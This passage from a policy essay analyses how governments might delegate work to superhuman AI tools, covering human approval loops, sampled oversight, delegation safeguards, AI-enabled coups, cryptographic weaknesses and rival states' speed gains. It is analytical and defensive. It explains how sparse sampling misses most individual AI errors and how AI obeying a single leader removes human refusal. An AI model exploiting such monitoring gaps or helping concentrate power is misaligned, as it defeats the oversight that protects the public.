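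All these studies measure average performance, while an agency may keep an approver mainly to prevent a rare disaster. A reviewer who lowers average performance could still be worth having if they prevented a severe enough disaster. An official may also know something that the tool doesn't, such as a promise the minister made last week. None of the studies tests how well people catch rare, serious mistakes by a tool that is better than any expert.

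### Dropping approvals for lack of staff

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for the person in charge. Someone in the loop approves every decision, someone on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and someone over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. People who approve every case tend to rubber-stamp when there are too many, those who watch for rare problems tend to stop paying attention, and those who review overall results tend to notice harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining the three positions, with case-by-case approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people.

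Some agencies may give up the first position because they can't staff it. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Budget cuts had left too few people and contractors, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

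Rojas attached the conditions that tools should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He said they should run without a person only where the agency has a strong framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected zone between them and the outside world. He also wanted continuous monitoring, and said the agency was still working out how to do all this.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, since whoever hands it over remains responsible for what happens. This is partly a different concern from Rojas's, which was whether anyone has time to check the decisions, because an agency can be fully responsible for decisions that nobody in it has read.

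Rojas's reason for dropping approvals, a staff shortage, is also weak by itself. When staff are short, each review takes time needed for other work, which favors fewer reviews in Sah and Stiglitz's model. But a shortage doesn't make the tools more accurate or their mistakes less harmful, so an agency could cut approvals well past the point where the time saved justifies the damage. His conditions address that danger by limiting what a tool can damage.

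### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has made the reduction in approvals depend on how well the AI has performed. In October 2026 it let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physician involvement decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. If the sample stays the same size, the physician's work in the third stage doesn't grow with the number of patients.

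In the early stages, an AI that chose badly for 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without a mistake. A clean record over 100 patients therefore makes an error rate above 3% unlikely, and a clean record over 500 does the same for rates above about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every mistake. If the physician noticed only half of them, an AI that was wrong for 6% of patients would also have about a 5% chance of appearing to have a clean record over 100.

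Weekly samples can reveal a persistent problem, but they miss most individual errors. Suppose the AI later writes 200 prescriptions a week, two of them bad, and the physician checks 20. About one weekly sample in five would include a bad one. After ten weeks, the physician has an 88% chance of having seen at least one, but by then about 20 patients have received the wrong treatment. That is probably tolerable for acne cream, but the same schedule would be reckless for a tool that decided which families lose their housing benefit, because an eviction is much harder to undo.

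### "Always involved" in military decisions

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

It is also unclear what "involved" requires. An operator who approves a target every 45 seconds, as Bloomberg's figures for the Maven targeting software imply, is involved in each decision. A commander who sets rules in the morning and reads a summary at night might also claim to be involved. How much a military portfolio could do in a day depends heavily on whether officials are in the loop, like the operator, or over it, like the commander.

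In an earlier and much narrower understanding, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government makes that decision very rarely, if ever, so keeping people in charge of it hardly reduces output. A rule that covered every military decision would reduce output much more, above all when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. Each side would have a reason to interpret the rule loosely, and neither could easily check whether a person on the other side had really decided anything.

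### What a delegation has to settle

An agency that drops approvals must decide in advance many things that officials would otherwise decide case by case. Tomašev and colleagues describe what a good delegation should specify. The table applies the main items in their framework to a made-up tool that repairs security flaws for a benefits agency.

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and limits | Repair moderate flaws in public websites, and leave payment systems alone |
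| Permissions | Change the code of those sites until Friday, with no access to claimants' records |
| Monitoring | Log every change and report daily, while an official reads 20 changes a week chosen at random |
| Reversal | Keep the old version for 30 days, and ask before making a change that nobody can undo |
| Escalation | Stop and ask if a site goes offline or two instructions conflict |
| Responsibility | The head of digital services answers for the results |

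Whether an action can be undone affects most of the other items. A tool that breaks a website during a repair can restore the old version without asking anybody, but nobody can recover a claimant's file once the tool has deleted the only copy. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want irreversible, high-stakes tasks to have tighter permissions and to be handed to a person as soon as something fails.

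They also recommend dividing a task until someone or something can check each piece. A test can show whether a repaired form still accepts applications, but an official or a trial with real users has to check whether the form is clear to a person who has just lost a job.

When a tool passes part of its task to other tools, it should hand on only the permissions that part requires, so that one compromised tool can't reach everything. For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", which are set points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. In an agency, a named official would presumably have to accept that responsibility, because nobody can discipline a program.

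If a tool constantly asks for help, officials get used to clicking yes, much as hospital staff stop noticing alarms that are usually false. Tomašev and colleagues want the tool to let routine work proceed without interruption and to require more effort from officials, such as writing down a reason, when stakes or uncertainty are high.

Officials may also lose the skill to judge hard cases. If tools handle everything routine, people see only unusual cases and failures, without the experience that used to prepare them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest sometimes giving people work that a tool could have done, to keep them in practice. This takes up officials' attention now to keep their judgment from getting worse later.

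The framework is a proposal, and much of it concerns markets in which AI agents bid for one another's work. Ordinary agencies would need only the simpler parts, but many aren't set up even for those. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six officials from six German agencies. Specialists in data protection or security typically examined a project when it started or changed, and could veto it. After approval, the agencies generally didn't treat oversight as a continuing job. Some officials reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the specialists.

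The six people were all recruited from a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and so small a group can't represent German government. But if their agencies are typical, an agency that stops approving individual cases may have nothing to replace those approvals with. The researchers think the departments that use AI agents should handle most day-to-day oversight, with some control from the centre. Officials in those departments already complained that overseeing imperfect tools added to a heavy workload.

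### Signing without deciding

Officials who keep every approval might not stay in charge either. Drawing on Chinese history, Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that leaders can keep the formal right to decide while real control passes to whoever prepares the decisions.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in his own hands. Neither he nor his successors could read everything that came in from the provinces. Grand secretaries took over the reading and attached a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved replies in red ink. He could reject any of them, but then he had to work out a different answer himself. Niu argues that in practice the secretaries' drafts became the emperor's decisions.

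Controlling the order in which documents arrive can have a similar effect. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him only after he had approved a campaign, it could not influence his decision, even though nobody had lied to him.

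Niu sees modern equivalents in software that drafts recommendations and selects the documents they are based on. The comparison is imperfect because the secretaries and eunuchs had ambitions, which a superhuman tool lacks. But someone has to choose the model, its sources and its instructions. In many agencies that will be a contractor or an IT office, which could gain the grand secretaries' influence without wanting it.

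The statistical evidence in *The Chancellor Trap* is weak. Niu followed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. The main estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and a stricter version of the test uses only six countries. Niu acknowledges that the data can't show whether governments with better online services had fewer failures or merely less visible ones. The result also isn't direct evidence of who made the decisions.

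Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, explains how approval can become meaningless even if everybody does their job well. An analyst might write that a repair is safe as long as payments go out on Thursday. An AI tool shortens this to "safe on the current schedule", and a manager's briefing shortens it to "safe". The director who signs has no reason to ask about the schedule, which changed last week. This is a case of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. Hill adds that the problem is losing the crucial condition, which can happen in a long report and be avoided in a one-page summary. The argument is theoretical, and Hill does not measure how often this happens.

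Niu recommends four safeguards. Software should record which documents it left out and why. Officials should have to wait or look at the evidence before approving a high-stakes decision. A separate team, with no stake in speed, should be able to block a system's release. Each important recommendation should come with a case against it. Most of these safeguards take officials' time, so no agency could apply them to everything.

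Approving less could free that time. An official who approves 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the agency delegates 390 of them, the official has 48 minutes for each of the other ten, enough to read the case against it and ask what the summary left out. The official might control more of what matters while approving far less. But someone has to pick the ten, and if the tool picks them, the official is in the position of the Tang emperor. A fixed rule could make some of the choices, for example by sending the official anything that can't be undone or that cuts off a person's income.

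### Officials who can refuse

Needing many officials to cooperate also protects the public from leaders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It points out that even dictators now rely on others to stay in power. Soldiers have to use force and civil servants have to carry out policies, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell the press. If AI systems do that work and obey one leader, far fewer people have to agree. An agency that cuts approvals to save time may therefore also remove people who could have said no.

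In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Attorney General Elliot Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. The refusals made the order a public scandal, and within days the White House agreed to hand over tapes Nixon had been withholding. If software had removed Cox by revoking his access, there would have been no resignations for the public to react to.

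Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic shows why it matters whether a leader can replace people who refuse. Suppose each of three officials would refuse an illegal order half the time. The order goes through 12.5% of the time if the leader needs all three to agree, but 87.5% of the time if the leader can ask them one after another until somebody agrees.

AI can weaken this check even if it replaces no officials. Nagawa argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they do or think (*Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, 2026). Governments now hold more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. A leader could use these records to find and punish officials who seem disloyal. The monitoring that reduces control loss in a well-run agency could also be used this way. Nagawa wants stronger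 legal protection for civil servants.

There is also a serious case for relying less on officials, because those who can block an illegal order can also block a lawful one they dislike, and voters can't remove them. Niu's history is largely about officials who gained power at the expense of the rulers they served, often with bad results for everyone else. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the court and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Soldiers have also carried out most coups, so a state that relied on fewer soldiers might be safer from military coups.

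Officials also often fail as a check. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to demand money, much of it not owed, from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. A royal commission found that officials had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. Niu notes that its staff had the authority to review individual files but seldom overturned the presumption of guilt.

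Most routine approvals, such as a doctor signing acne prescriptions or an engineer approving website repairs, do little to protect against a would-be dictator. Refusal matters most for orders to arrest or attack people, cut off their income, search their records or interfere with an election. A government could delegate a large share of its ordinary work and still require several people's consent for those orders.

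Tools might also refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for AI systems that could help someone seize power. A tool that always refused would be a better check than officials who comply half the time, but only if the leader couldn't have it retrained. The government could require several independent officials to agree unanimously to any change in the tool's rules. Unanimity makes sense here because such changes would be rare and a bad one could do enormous harm.

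## Which achievements need many human decisions, and which need few?

Even an agency that drops most of its approval steps will leave some decisions to people. How much those decisions limit a government depends on what it is trying to achieve. Sometimes a few people can understand and use a single result, but a military campaign needs new decisions every day for months or years. Other changes require thousands of organizations outside the government to do their part.

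### One finding that a few people can use

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms.

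The news had already reached two governments through a few people. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly to US officials. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre then heard from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. But the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how quickly the news reached either government.

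If a government wanted to exploit a weakness like this one instead of repairing it, six mathematicians might need to understand the attack, and one minister would have to approve its use against a rival's diplomatic messages. An agency whose officials can act on only 15 outputs a day could easily make the attack one of the 15. Nobody has reported a government exploiting a weakness of this kind.

The example is favourable because the mathematicians could test the attack on a message whose contents they already knew, and few policy plans are that easy to check.

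### Using a broken code every day

Reading a rival's messages for years takes much more human work than finding the weakness in their cipher. In the Second World War, German forces changed the settings of their Enigma cipher machines every day, so British codebreakers had to keep working out the new settings. A few mathematicians supplied the main ideas, starting with Marian Rejewski in Poland, who worked out the machine's wiring in 1932. By early 1945, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and its outstations.

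AI tools could now do most of what those people did, such as finding the settings, translating messages and indexing names. Deciding what to do with the messages would be harder to hand over. A small group of officers in the Admiralty's Submarine Tracking Room used the decoded messages to steer convoys away from German submarines. They had to keep making these decisions because the submarines moved too.

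An office that can make 24 decisions a day needs ten working days to finish a plan that requires 240, but it will miss nine-tenths of the decisions in a campaign that requires 240 every day. Standing rules can settle some decisions in advance, but an opponent may work out what the office knows by watching it follow a rule. If every convoy had turned away from every hidden submarine, the Germans might have guessed that Britain was reading their messages. Before attacking supply ships in the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane for the enemy to notice, so that the plane would seem to have found the ships.

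A tool could vary its responses to hide the pattern, but somebody would still have to decide how many ships to risk in order to keep the secret, and might have to reconsider as the war went on.

### Moving everyone to new encryption

Defending against the weaknesses announced in December takes a different kind of effort. The US government wants organizations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers that could eventually break much of today's encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI say the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses they found.

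President Trump had already ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in June 2026. The move requires coordination and planning that do not themselves replace any algorithms. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the budget office and the National Cyber Director lead the work. The Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security write guidance, the State Department encourages foreign governments to follow, and a procurement council sets rules for contractors. Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* reports that each agency had 30 days to name a migration lead, and that the budget office had 90 days to ask agencies for inventories and plans.

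Agencies must change how their most important systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and how they sign data by the end of 2031, according to The Hacker News (2026). National security systems have a separate timetable. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) says agencies have until 2035 to finish, though some reports treat 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal government.

Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is harder than choosing a new one. *Intent-Based Cryptographic API Design for Cryptographic Agility* (2026) says that the greatest difficulty in past transitions was finding, updating, testing and redeploying every affected application. Many organizations don't know where they use cryptography, according to *Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability* (2026). AI tools could search their code, rewrite it and run the tests. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant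 encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants operators to sort through equipment that nobody can patch. People have to fund and install the replacements.

Two earlier replacements of cryptographic standards each took more than a decade. A panellist quoted by SC Media recalled that replacing SHA-1, an algorithm that produces digital fingerprints of data, was supposed to take five years and took about 12. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) says that moving from the DES encryption standard to its successor took 16 years, and concludes that the transition to quantum-safe cryptography will take at least ten. For a single large company, *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* (2025) estimates five to ten years, including budgeting and procurement as well as technical work.

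The ten-year minimum looks too pessimistic for much of the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, just over two years after the US published its main standards. A few companies make most browsers and run many of the servers behind popular websites, so one company's decision can protect millions of people. Many users get the new encryption through automatic updates, without deciding anything.

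How long a change takes therefore depends more on how many organizations must separately decide to make it than on how many machines it affects. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight of the largest technology companies backed a faster transition but set no common deadline. A water company with 30-year-old pumps may need far longer than any of them, and its pumps barely show up in a measure of internet traffic.

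Organizations that upgrade slowly also hold back the others, because both ends of a connection must support the new method. If 90% of organizations have upgraded and every organization is equally likely to contact any other, the new method protects only 81% of connections.

Speed matters because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. A common rule of thumb, the Mosca inequality, warns of trouble when

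years the data must stay secret + years the migration takes > years until someone can break the encryption.

Suppose diplomatic files must stay secret for 20 years, migrating to new encryption takes four, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in ten. Files sent just before the migration ends would have to stay secret until year 24, but attackers could read them from year ten. AI tools that cut the migration to a month would protect later messages but not the ones spies have already copied. Attackers could also break the old encryption sooner if new mathematical weaknesses are found.

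The new standards may not last either. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of them, though it found no practical way to break them. If AI found a serious weakness every five years and organizations took ten years to replace an algorithm, they would never catch up. Security specialists therefore want systems that let an organization replace one algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. Such systems take more work now but would make each later change much smaller.

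### Waiting for cells and patients

Some delays would remain even if every official had unlimited time and authority. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins, with specialized models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News's summary of a Nature report. To find out which designs work, a laboratory has to make the proteins, often by growing cells that produce them, and measure whether they bind.

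If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test 26 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. At 22%, it would need 13. But the laboratory can test all 26 at the same time, so better designs might save a lot of money but hardly any time.

A protein that binds to its target is a long way from being a medicine. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how much work can remain after the discovery. The company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if things go well. Lung scarring usually worsens over months and years, so researchers must wait to see whether treated patients decline more slowly than others.

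That wait is physical. Another is legal, because regulators won't let a company sell a drug without enough evidence. A legislature could lower the standard, but patients would take on more of the risk. Organizational delays include the time hospitals spend negotiating contracts and the time applications spend in a regulator's queue, and AI might help with both. The estimate of three to four years doesn't separate the physical, legal and organizational delays.

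Covid-19 vaccines give a better idea of how far organizations can shorten such work. In January 2020 Moderna settled on a design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. The UK authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost 11 months later. The previous record, for the mumps vaccine, was about four years. Governments and companies saved time by overlapping stages of testing and paying for production before they knew the results. Pfizer and BioNTech still had to give volunteers a second dose three weeks after the first, then wait until enough of them had caught the virus to compare the vaccine and placebo groups.

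### When rivals have different tools

A state may care less about how high its own ceiling is than about whether it is higher than a rival's. Suppose State A's tools work 100 times as fast as people, State B's work ten times as fast, and people still do 10% of the work in both. By Amdahl's law, A speeds up 9.2-fold and B 5.3-fold, the same gains as in the audit office. So although A's tools are ten times as fast as B's, A gets the work done only 1.7 times as fast.

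The table shows what happens if a state reduces the share of work that people keep and adds tools that work 20 times as fast as people.

| Share of work that people keep | Tools 10 times as fast | Tools 20 times as fast | Tools 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 14.5 | 33.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 16.8 | 50.3 |

If A cut the human share to 2%, its gain would rise to about 34-fold, far more than it could get from better tools alone. Reorganizing helps B less. At a 2% human share, B's gain is 8.5-fold, still below A's gain without any changes, and B would have to cut the share below 1% to overtake an unreformed A. But if B's tools were 20 times as fast as people, its gain at a 2% share would be 14.5-fold, clearly higher than an unreformed A's.

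The state that reorganizes can therefore beat the state with better tools, provided its own tools aren't too far behind. If both states cut the human share to 2%, however, the difference in tools matters more, and A's lead grows from 1.7 to about four.

The example assumes that both states start at the same speed, that their officials work equally fast and that better tools create no extra work for people. It also assumes that a state can cut the human share without letting more bad outputs through. Simply removing approvals might raise the number in the table but make the state weaker.

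Comparing speeds can also miss results that only one side can get. For example, A's tools might be the only ones that can find a weakness in B's encryption. Even a modest lead in speed can become large over time. A state that develops weapons 1.7 times as fast as its rival does in a decade what would take the rival 17 years.

Sometimes the lead depends on when each side finishes reorganizing. Suppose A gets a new tool six months before B but takes two years to reorganize its forces around it, while B takes one. B will be using the tool properly six months before A.

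### Carriers, armies and judgment

Several scholars of military technology have found that being first to invent something is a poor predictor of who gains most from it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization has to change to use it. Large, established forces may be slow to adopt an innovation that is cheap but requires major changes to how they work.

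Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. That year the new Royal Air Force took over the navy's aircraft, and the navy didn't regain full control of its carrier planes until 1939. By then the American and Japanese navies had moved ahead in carrier aviation. Divided control was one reason, but Britain also had less money and different enemies to plan for.

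Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many engineers who could spread new machinery across industries, and less because it led in inventing it. By this reasoning, a government with many competent users of AI might gain more than one with the best model.

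Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, often takes a similar view. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), he and the economist Avi Goldfarb argued that by making prediction easier, AI makes good data and human judgment more valuable. Armed forces with the institutions to supply both should benefit more from AI.

In the more polemical *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) argues that no technology can automate the whole military cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Sensors observe, weapons act and AI can fill in missing data, but people still supply the goals and values that guide the rest. He thinks the real security problems of AI lie in "normal organizations and politics". These include leaders who expect too much of automation, start long wars that it fails to win, or neglect their own people's skills.

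He also puts the chance of AI that exceeds people in every kind of thinking at about zero. That forecast matters little for a portfolio of superhuman tools, because he accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks. His argument about judgment is more relevant, but he doesn't show how much judgment each task needs. He doesn't claim that organization will decide which state comes out ahead.

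### The case for a decisive lead

Lindsay argues against writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects advanced AI to give its owner "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". He also quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which officials worry that a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

The table treats the quality of the tools and the human share as separate, but these writers make a strong case that better AI may take over the human share too. Aschenbrenner expects AI that can join an organization much like a new remote employee, so the organization would avoid most of the reorganizing. AI could also speed up the research that produces the next AI, so a small lead might grow. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before gives this point some support. However, AI that took over the human share by directing itself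 would no longer be a superhuman tool.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had perhaps a 20- or 30-year lead in technology, and it won the ground war in 100 hours with very few losses. Aschenbrenner cites this example in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to compress decades of military research into a few years, which could create a gap at least as wide.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle had already disputed this explanation of the war in a 1996 article. US Marines also lost very few vehicles, although many of their tanks were older models than the Army's. Biddle argued that advanced weapons were devastating because Iraqi forces made mistakes, such as preparing poor defensive positions and failing to warn their main forces of an attack. On his account, a technological lead does most damage to a badly organized opponent, and a more skilful army might have lost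 far less to the same technology.

The case for a decisive lead is strongest if a few results like the cryptographic finding would be enough to create one. One state could then use its discovery quickly while its rival tried to coordinate thousands of organizations. But a discovery may not stay exclusive for long. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in recent months, though they don't say whether they found the same ones, and they warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

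Disarming a nuclear rival would be much harder than reading its messages. If the rival has 200 weapons and an attack has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

A cyberattack on a shared command system might disable many weapons at once, so the chances of disabling each one would no longer be independent. The attack might need only one decision from a leader. But the leader couldn't fully rehearse it on the real system without risking discovery, and would have to trust an analysis that few people could follow. If the analysis were wrong, the rival could fire back.
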